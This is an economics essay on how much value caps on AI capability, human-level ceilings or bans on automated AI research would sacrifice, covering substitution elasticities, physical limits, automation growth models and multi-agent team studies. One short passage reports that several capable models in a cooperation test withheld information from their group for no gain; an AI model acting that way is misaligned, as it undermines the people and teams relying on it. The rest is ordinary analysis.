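The value of σ is the weakest point in the argument. Jones and Tonetti's case for 0.3 begins with studies of how easily capital replaces labor, which mostly find values below 1. One review of that literature supports an average of 0.3, and more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper limits for σ, because businesses can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look easier to swap than individual tasks are. They also cite the share of private business income that goes to information technology, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, that share should have risen.

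Other economists choose higher values of σ. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates run from below 1 to above it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually assume 0.5 to 0.67, and that for research itself, estimates of how well computing power replaces researchers run from not at all to very well. With σ at 0.9, infinite cognitive work would multiply output by 38 instead of 1.19. If σ is 0.5, the rough formula gives a Φ of about 1.3 for the slow version of the flywheel, so growth would keep accelerating there as well. The argument that a ceiling on AI would sacrifice little value because of bottlenecks relies on a number that economists have measured only indirectly, for an economy in which machines could not yet think.

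The most general objection is that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to data that end between 2017 and 2023, so it could be right about electricity and tractors and wrong about AI. One doubt raised in the critique is whether the difficulty of finding new ideas would stay the same once AI can read and combine everything scientists have written. The fast version partly addresses this by letting the whole economy behave like the computer industry, but even that industry had human engineers. Jones doesn't claim that the past settles the matter. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he called another stretch of 2 percent growth the worst case and said he expected AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over the next five.

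The critics have suggested what a better model might include, but they concede that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. For now, the weak-link model is the best available explanation of why American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year through 150 years of great inventions, but it is a less reliable guide to how long that will last.

### Which physical limits yield to better design?

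If physical work is the bottleneck, the value of superhuman intelligence depends on how much it could improve that work. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might keep raising productivity at physical tasks indefinitely, or that natural laws might cap that productivity. As an example, they compare computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, which have become only modestly more efficient.

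Carnot's theorem limits how much electricity better engineering can get from gas. An engine running on heat can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of that heat into useful work, where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides in kelvin. A modern gas turbine runs at roughly 1,900 kelvin and gives off its waste heat at about 300, so the limit is 84 percent. The best gas plants reach about 64 percent, so even a perfect design would get less than a third more electricity from the same gas, unless the turbine could run hotter.

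But the theorem doesn't limit how much energy people can collect by other means. Sunlight delivers thousands of times as much power to the Earth as humanity uses. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) replies similarly to many arguments from physical limits, observing that they seldom include an estimate of how much growth the limits would still allow. For energy, the limits probably allow a lot. Making panels, laying cables and getting permission to connect them all slow the supply. Smarter design could make panels cheaper to produce and install, but each one would still have to be installed.

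Engineers can often use less of a scarce material or do without it. Many electric cars now run on lithium iron phosphate batteries, which human chemists developed and which need neither cobalt nor nickel. AI that could search through possible materials faster would probably find more such substitutes, if laboratories could make and test them. But when a product does need copper, someone has to mine it, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. Better geology would shorten the search for ore, though the permits, roads and shafts would still take years.

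Construction has improved less than almost any other industry. According to official figures, the average American construction worker produced less in 2020 than in 1970, despite fifty years of better software for architects and engineers. Some delays are physical and have known remedies. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, for instance, but a factory can cast the pieces in advance so builders don't have to wait. Other delays come from zoning rules and inspections, which better design doesn't remove.

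Experiments are often the bottleneck in science. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research into four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. Productivity in the four stages multiplies together, so Oettl warns that a bottleneck at any one of them constrains the whole process. But multiplication also means that gains at the other stages can make up for a bottleneck. If AI made the first three stages ten times as productive and left the fourth unchanged, research as a whole would become a thousand times as productive. That could happen only if better questions and designs made each test far more informative. It wouldn't happen in fields like drug development, where every idea needs its own slow test.

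How far design can replace testing depends on how well scientists already understand what they are testing. Aircraft engineers simulate much of what they once measured in wind tunnels, because they know the equations that govern airflow and have enough computing power to approximate their solutions. Nobody has equations like that for the human body. A superintelligence might work some of them out, but only with new measurements from living patients.

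## Does explosive growth need superhuman AI or only human-level AI?

Weak links limit growth only while people must do some of the essential work. If machines could do all of it, growth in most standard models would far exceed anything in the historical record. Economists usually call growth explosive when world output rises by 30 percent a year or more. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, while at 3 percent it takes more than twenty. How much value would be lost under a ceiling on AI capability depends partly on whether explosive growth requires machines smarter than people.

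### Why full automation changes growth

Companies today can build more machines but not more workers. Suppose output depends on labor and capital (buildings and equipment), and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Doubling both would double output, but doubling capital alone would raise it by only 26 percent. Each further doubling costs twice as much and brings the same percentage gain, so investment alone can't sustain growth.

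Now suppose that a company can buy a machine worker, meaning an AI with a robot body where the job needs one, that can do anything a human employee can. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey that appeared in revised form in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, begin with the simplest version:

$$Y = AK + BL$$

Y is total output and K is the value of all the machines. A is what a dollar's worth of machines yields in a year, here counted after running costs and depreciation. L is the number of people and B is what each of them produces. The two kinds of output simply add up, because a machine can replace a person in any job. If society reinvests a share r of its output in more machines, the stock grows each year by r(AK + BL). Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

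$$\text{growth of } K = rA + \frac{rBL}{K}$$

The last term is the part that comes from human workers, and it shrinks toward zero as machines multiply. Growth settles at rA and stays there without new technology, because each additional machine is as productive as the one before.

For example, suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 and yields $50,000 a year after running costs and depreciation. If owners reinvest half the yield, every four machines fund one more each year, and the stock grows by 25 percent a year. A thousand machines become about 9,300 in ten years and 87,000 in twenty.

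The effect on the whole economy is small at first. Suppose machines initially produce 1 percent of output, and people's own output stays constant and they consume all of it. The economy grows by only 0.25 percent in the first year. After 21 years the machines produce as much as the people, and the economy grows by about 12 percent a year. Ten years later it grows by about 23 percent a year.

| Cost of a machine worker | Yield per year | Growth of the stock, with half reinvested | Time to double |
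|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 12.5% | 5.9 years |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 5% | 14 years |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | 2.5% | 28 years |

In the bottom row, machines can do every job, yet growth is no faster than it is now. Explosive growth requires machine workers that are both capable and cheap relative to what they produce.

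This derivation requires machine workers about as good as the people they replace in every job, including physical ones, but not smarter. The human-level ceiling would therefore leave explosive growth possible, since it allows any number of copies. Superhuman ability could raise A, by making each machine more productive, or lower the machines' cost. If technology keeps raising A, growth speeds up, and Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. How much of this acceleration depends on automated research is a separate question.

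The tool ceiling would eventually stop the process, because growth would still depend on human oversight. Suppose that each person can supervise at most 100 machine workers. If the stock of machines started at one per person and grew 25 percent a year, it would reach that limit in about 21 years. After that, growth could be no faster than the rate at which people got better at supervising.

### How large the published estimates are

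Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI put a price on the machine worker in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They estimated the computing needed to match a human brain at 10^15 operations a second, which at 2023 prices meant about $15,000 of hardware and electricity per worker. Their model also gives machine workers buildings and equipment to use, so investment has to cover both. They found that growth reaches 30 percent a year if the cost of a machine worker is no more than

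$$r^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where r is again the share of output that society invests. At $15,000, that share is 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produced. Computing was getting cheaper by half about every two and a half years, however, which would bring the $150,000 down to about $9,400 in a decade.

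The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot for a job such as welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required investment would rise from 20 to 83 percent of output. That is the extreme case, since an AI accountant doesn't need a robot, but the price of robots could still matter more than the price of the AI itself.

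Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that putting the chance below 20 percent would be unreasonable. They warn against greater confidence because they are applying growth models to conditions nobody has observed.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh arrived at a lower growth rate, 18 percent a year, in scenarios published in 2024. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, explains where it comes from. Machines produce half their own value each year and a tenth of them wear out, which leaves a return of 40 percent. At that return, people in the model choose to invest 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent. If they invested 25 percent, closer to what rich countries manage today, growth with the same machines would be only 2.5 percent. Latham-Proença uses the 18 percent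 as a benchmark and says it isn't an empirical estimate.

The most detailed simulation is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which anyone can run online. In it, investment buys chips and better algorithms. Some of the computing power trains larger models that can do more kinds of work, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do it. It assumes the world invests whatever amount gives people the most consumption over time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent.

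These results look incompatible with the finding that infinite cognitive work would give GDP a one-time boost of 19 percent. Part of the difference comes from σ, which is about 0.6 in the simulation and 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's calculation. In the simulation, machines also become able to do more tasks over time, and investment is enormous. By contrast, Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

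Potlogea and Ho tested whether the result held when investors were unsure how far automation could go, companies captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never found other jobs. Growth was still 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

The simulation was already far off for 2025, when its planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Potlogea and Ho thought its prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. By comparison, the modest scenario from Korinek and colleagues has AI adding less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The simulation is more useful for showing what drives growth than for predicting when it will happen.

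The model assumes a fixed list of tasks that people already do, so it leaves out any value from abilities beyond human ones. Its explosive growth comes entirely from AI matching people cheaply and in large numbers. The model also assumes that the share of work AI can do depends on the computing used in training, so a cap on training like Aguirre's could stop automation partway, even if the cap were meant only to prevent superintelligence.

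Epoch AI also concedes that the simulation treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for every kind of human labor. The technical paper on *GATE* explains that this was for lack of good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what it takes to automate them. The paper also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster.

### Robots that build robots

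*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies the same logic to factories. Once robots can do skilled manual work, they can mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the power plants and chip factories that supply them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion.

Their calculation starts with a job that pays $50,000 a year. A robot that works almost around the clock puts in about five times an employee's hours, so they value its work at $250,000 a year and subtract $25,000 for electricity, computing and wear. A robot costing $100,000 would then pay for itself in less than six months, and if the owners spent all the returns on more robots, the number of robots would double in the same time.

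This is much faster than anything in the table, and it probably describes only the first robots. The $250,000 figure depends on the work staying as valuable as it is today. A warehouse that runs all night still needs enough goods to move, and there may be no work paying $50,000 a shift for the thousandth robot in a town. The yield will stay this high only if everything the robots work with multiplies too. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has $70 trillion of capital for 165 million workers, or about $424,000 each, so the robot could be the cheapest part of the job.

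MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a slower estimate based on construction times. High-tech factories and power plants take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years, and three quarters of them did only that, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years, or grow 32 percent a year. That would be just over the explosive threshold and roughly twice the fastest one-year growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite from China's boom, when the country could copy technology already developed elsewhere.

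The robots wouldn't have to look like people, because the growth calculation needs only a set of machines that can together reproduce the whole set. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* regards the idea of humanoids simply taking over factory jobs as cartoonish, and expects AI to transform production without hordes of robots building more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humanoids to be useful at first, because today's workplaces suit human bodies, and specialized machines to replace them later.

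### Regulation, resources and demand

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to coordinate for decades despite enormous incentives to defect. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and tried to stop exports of textile machinery, but smugglers got both out. Advanced AI would be harder to hide than a blueprint, because it needs large data centers that inspectors can find. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could enforce limits on very large training runs until better algorithms made such large runs unnecessary. Ordinary rules could also slow growth unintentionally, for example by requiring a person to supervise AI in hospitals and courts.

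A ceiling is a form of regulation, so the same argument applies. If governments can't hold back a technology this valuable, a ceiling will fail and little growth will be lost. If they can, whether explosive growth happens will depend on the ceiling's terms.

Limits on land and energy would eventually stop explosive growth, but perhaps not soon. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up, so Erdil and Besiroglu see room for output to grow about a hundredfold even if each dollar of output needs as much land as now. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 18 years. Trammell and Korinek assume natural resources keep a constant 5 percent share of income. In their model, if technology improves by 1 percent a year, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5 to 20 percent. That share is close to today's, but it could rise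 in an economy a hundred times larger, which would slow growth.

Copper could run short sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough solar panels to multiply the world's energy supply by 100 would need about 20 billion tons of it. Known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones contain about 6.6 billion. The rest would have to come from much poorer rock or be replaced by a substitute, so better engineering might be very valuable here.

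Demand could also limit growth if people insist on human providers. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet spectators still pay to watch people play. If customers accepted only people for 10 percent of tasks and all workers moved into those tasks, output could still rise more than a thousandfold with σ at 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu prefer, or about 27-fold with σ at 0.3. A 27-fold rise over thirty years would be growth of about 12 percent a year, which is very fast but not explosive.

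The same arithmetic applies when people keep control for safety. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a future in which people deliberately make AI less independent and reserve a quarter of all tasks for themselves. With σ at one third, output rises about eightfold and then stalls, so growth would be explosive only if the whole gain arrived within about eight years. They think such an arrangement, which a tool ceiling would require by law, could plausibly prevent explosive growth, though they don't expect it to happen.

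Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that in the near term AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably near the lower end. It expects people to keep legal responsibility for the work and to manage teams of AI agents. The estimate describes an unregulated market, but a tool ceiling would require a similar division of labor. Even 3 extra points would roughly double the world's growth rate.

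### Would good enough robots arrive in time?

The difficulty of robotics is the most serious of these objections, because full automation includes the last and hardest physical jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years, since that is about 12 percent a year. They doubt that automation could take that long and consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition. They also expect most of the growth near the end, because the last tasks to be automated hold back everything else until then. If weak links do limit growth this way, explosive growth would begin around the time robots became good at the jobs they now do worst.

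MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They think controlling the robots' movements is an AI problem that better algorithms and larger models should solve. Inference Magazine describes a stronger version of this view among people at AI companies, who expect a superintelligence to work out how to build robots as capable as people. If they are right, explosive growth would be possible in principle with only human-level AI, but there would be no superintelligence to design the robots it needs.

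However, nobody has shown that the engineer must be superhuman. Human engineers have already built surgical robots that can peel a quail egg without tearing the membrane, although a surgeon controls them. A human-level ceiling would also allow many expert-level AIs to work on the problem. The research ceiling might be a greater obstacle, because the software that controls a robot is itself AI. Regulators would have to decide whether training a more dexterous robot counts as research that produces better AI.

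The cost of machines matters as much as their skill. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine can do every job at some price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable, even if it never improves. But if wages rose by 2 percent a year, a robot that cost ten times as much as the worker it replaced would take 116 years to break even. If the cost of robots also halved every three years, the rate Latham-Proença uses for machine costs, it would take about nine years.

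Solar panels give some idea of how fast human engineers can lower prices without superhuman help. Their price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, halving about every six and a half years. At that pace, the robot would become cheaper than the worker about 18 years after someone first built a robot that could do all the work.

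## Can many fast copies of human-level AI replace a smarter mind?

A human-level ceiling on AI would still allow any number of expert-level copies. If enough copies could do whatever a smarter mind can do, the ceiling would take away little of AI's value. But some discoveries may need an idea that no expert could have, and no number of expert-level copies could make those discoveries.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

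Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways to surpass human intelligence, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and other animals, and no number of chimpanzees could prove a theorem, however long they worked.

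The human-level ceiling clearly rules out only the quality form of superintelligence, and only when the system is superior across a broad range of tasks. It would still allow a system that surpassed every mathematician but was ordinary at everything else, as well as a collective superintelligence made of expert-level copies.

It is harder to say whether speed alone would make an AI superintelligent. An expert-level AI that ran 100 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in under four days. It could count as superintelligent because it outperforms every human, or as human-level because it has no ideas that a human expert couldn't have had. The limit on speed is likely to be high, since electronic components run about ten million times as fast as neurons. But a very fast AI would still have to wait for the outside world. For an AI running 100 times as fast as a person, waiting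 a day for an experiment would be like a person waiting more than three months.

Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. So even if AI stalled at human level, many fast copies might be able to work out how to get past that limit.

### How growth models count researchers

Most economic models of research treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the standard equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

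$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. E is research effort, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes." Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, there is no duplication and the rate doubles.

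Since E is a single total, two researchers who are each half as productive as a good one can replace the good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli notes that the equation implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

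In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a single game over the internet, though he found it one of the hardest of his career. His opponents discussed each move and voted on it. The result doesn't prove that a large group can never beat a stronger player, because a vote picks the most popular move, which may not be the best one that anybody found.

The value of λ matters enormously when copies are cheap:

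| λ | Progress with twice as many researchers | Progress with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 250 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times |

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. Taken literally, this means a laboratory could dismiss 999 of its 1,000 researchers and keep a quarter of its progress, which seems too pessimistic about the value of extra researchers. They found higher values in studies that measured research effort by labor, which is the relevant measure for AI copies. They also found signs of publication bias.

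Duplication is also hard to tell apart from ideas getting harder to find. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reports, based on four lists of discoveries, that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The participant blames the way science is organized, which would mean a low λ. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, which would mean a high β. The count is informal and fits both explanations.

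In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Philip Trammell (2026) thinks the standard equation is too generous even with a low λ, because it still allows arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers join. Trammell's example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. At any moment, there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes at once, raise the limit. Trammell expects the limit to be much higher for AI researchers than for people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly.

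Faster copies avoid part of this problem because one researcher thinking ten times as fast can build each step on the last, while ten researchers may repeat one another's work. If λ is 0.5, 100 copies make progress 10 times as fast as one copy, but a single copy running 100 times as fast could make progress nearly 100 times as fast on a problem that needs only thought.

### The best of a million attempts

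When only the best result matters, as with a proof or a drug design, extra copies help by making more attempts. Suppose, as an illustration, that the quality of each attempt is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected quality of the best of N attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma\, a_N$$

where μ is the average quality and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely attempts vary. About two thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation of the average. The number a_N is about 3.2 for 1,000 attempts and 4.9 for 1,000,000.

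Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to a million therefore raises the best result by only about 1.6 standard deviations. A mind whose attempts were 1.6 standard deviations better on average, and just as variable, would do as well in 1,000 attempts as the weaker mind does in a million.

The smarter mind's advantage grows as problems get harder. If a problem needs an idea 10 standard deviations above a human-level system's average, the system would need roughly 10^23 attempts to have one. A mind whose average is 5 standard deviations higher would need about 3.5 million. Enough attempts could in principle solve the problem in either case, but only the smarter mind could solve it with existing computers.

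The illustration overstates the value of copies because it assumes that their attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it for decades. If half of the variation in quality came from luck that all the copies shared, the best of a million attempts would average only 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, barely better than the best of a thousand independent attempts. Companies could reduce this problem by training copies to think differently, even if AI never surpassed human level.

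Using many copies also requires a way to identify the best attempt. A computer can check a million proofs written in Lean, but a million drug designs would need laboratory tests and then clinical trials.

### When a few ideas are worth more than all the rest

Extremely good attempts are much more common in a fat-tailed distribution than in a normal one, where they are extremely rare, so making many attempts helps far more when the tail is fat. One kind of fat tail is a power law with exponent α, in which doubling a high score divides the share of attempts that reach it by 2^α. If α is 2, a quarter of the attempts that score at least 1,000 also score at least 2,000. The table gives the expected best score when the average attempt scores 100.

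| Attempts | Normal, standard deviation 15 | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 900 | 2,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 | 9,000 | 89,000 |

Going from a thousand attempts to a million raises the best score by 16 percent under the normal distribution, but multiplies it by 10 under a power law with α = 3 and by 32 with α = 2. When α = 2, four times as many copies would match a mind whose every attempt was twice as good. If research works this way, capping AI at human level would sacrifice very little value as long as copies were cheap.

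In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum concluded that the distribution of ideas must have a fat tail, close to a power law. The number of researchers has multiplied for a long time while productivity has grown at a fairly steady rate. If ideas came from a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, each new generation of researchers would have added less and growth would have slowed.

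Charles Jones later showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that thin tails can produce steady growth too, if new ideas are combinations of old ones. Each combination is a draw, and each new ingredient doubles the number of draws, so ten ingredients give about a thousand and twenty give about a million. We therefore can't tell from steady past growth which distribution is right.

If Kortum's explanation is right, running more copies to make more attempts is enough, but if Jones's is right, the number of combinations soon exceeds what any number of copies could try. A hundred ingredients make about 10^30 combinations, and a million copies testing one each per second would need about 40 million billion years. Choosing which combinations to try then matters more than the number of attempts, and a smarter mind might be much better at choosing. Human experts also choose well, so Jones's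 model alone doesn't show how much better a superhuman mind would be.

### Teams of agents against stronger models

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 test, in which players must discover the rules by trial and error. Teams of five agents sharing notes in a common folder won 8 percent of the time. It would take 33 agents working separately to win as often. In one game, all 64 agents that played alone lost, but teams of five won 65 percent of the time.

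Still, the teams of weaker models failed at most of the games. Park and colleagues note that newer, better models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the same test.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave up to 100 agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 hours for each of 12 difficult tasks, including speeding up software for graphics chips. On average, the best of ten teams of ten scored 27 percent higher than the best of 100 agents working alone. The largest gains came on tasks that single agents rarely managed. On one, translating difficult mathematics into a form computers can check, the best lone agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

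Wang and colleagues also compared teams of the small model with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at equal cost. The teams won on four of eight tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the teams, because Wang and colleagues counted only chip rental for the small model, while OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit. It still shows that more copies can make up for a weaker model on some demanding tasks. All 12 tasks had an automatic scorer, which is when extra attempts help most.

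Larger teams aren't always better. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30 percent. Large teams tend to settle on one approach and stop exploring. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also worked in groups.

Better organization can increase the number of AI copies that can usefully work together. In Qi, Zhao and colleagues' *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post their findings to a shared store and search it. Each search returns only a few messages and ranks those that other agents have cited higher, so no agent has to read everything. With this system, a very small model's score on a hard web-research test rose from 38 percent with one agent to 65 percent with sixteen.

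The gains from adding more agents depended on the task. When the agents had to find contradictions scattered through software manuals, their score improved with each doubling of their number and reached 51 percent at 128 agents. On mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came by 16 agents, and the score leveled off just below 60 percent. Searching documents is easy to divide among many agents. The remaining proofs probably required something the model lacked, which more copies couldn't supply.

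Splitting a task among agents can also make the results worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 comparisons between a team and a single agent, giving both the same total computing budget. The best teams did 81 percent better than one agent on financial analysis, where different agents could study different documents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. A single agent could craft an item in three steps, while a team used its budget assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory.

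Teams also stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), this threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 percent of new cases. But the budgets were fixed, so the teams had no more computing than the single agent they competed against. If AI stayed at human level, a government or company could buy more computing, so extra copies might still help as models improve.

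More capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models told to earn as much as possible for the group. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. Human-level copies could probably work together better than current teams do, since developers have only begun to train models to cooperate.

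### Thinking longer or training a better model

A company can also get better results by using more computing power while a model works on a problem, instead of training a better model. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many programs to play the board game Hex. A program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much computing power to search for each move. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so search works unusually well in it.

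Extra time alone can do very little for today's agents. When Wang and colleagues doubled the working time on one task from 6 hours to 12, the average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours used as much computing as one agent working for 12, and scored about 5 points more than one agent working for 6. This suggests that a copy running twice as fast would mostly get stuck sooner, unless the model can keep having new ideas. A human-level system might keep having them, as a good scientist can over a year, but then its long attention span would be part of its quality.

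Models are also getting better at using extra computing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after the main training stage amount to a threefold increase in efficiency each year. Many of these improvements teach a model to reason for longer before it answers. A treaty that capped only the computing used in the main stage would let these gains continue.

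### What a cap on capability leaves free

A treaty that limits what each model can do does not limit how many copies run or how fast. The number of copies would keep growing even if nobody bought another chip. By one estimate Tadepalli uses, the computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. At the central rate, a data center that could run 1,000 expert-level copies today could run a million in about six years. In the normal-distribution illustration, this increase is worth as much as a mind 1.6 standard deviations better, but an inspector testing the model would find no change. Tadepalli recommends that governments slow these efficiency gains before they slow gains in capability.

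A limit on total running speed, like Aguirre's 10^20 operations a second, would restrict both the number of copies and how fast they run. But it would treat very different uses alike, since a million copies each tutoring a different child could keep the chips as busy as a million copies working on one weapon. The second group is a collective because its members share their work. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to examine the software connecting the copies.

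If a treaty caps only the capability of each model, countries keep most of the benefits of running many copies, along with the danger from very large groups of fast AI experts. Capping total computing power as well would reduce that danger, but tutoring, medical advice and research would then compete for the same limited supply of chips.

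## How much would be lost by banning automated AI research?

A ban on automated AI research would still let any number of AI copies do almost any other job. The loss would depend on how much faster AI would improve if it did the research itself, and on how much of AI's value relies on rapid improvement. The companies that would have to obey the ban expect a large speed-up, but their evidence that it has begun is mixed.

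### What the companies report

Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within the next few years. They thought that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated three new models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet the flagship model, Sol, did the later stages of the smaller Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

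*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes more striking figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

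Google DeepMind has made two statements that are hard to reconcile. In October, the company published Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

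Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping progress at its usual pace, and the index would then show no speed-up. The October statement is still the better evidence, because it rests on a measurement over time, and an executive discussing a run of new products has reasons to sound optimistic.

### Why research may matter less than the companies expect

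Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expect research to be among AI's greatest contributions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. In the United States, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and about half of that came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year, and they credit public research with about as much, so research accounts for about 20 percent of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

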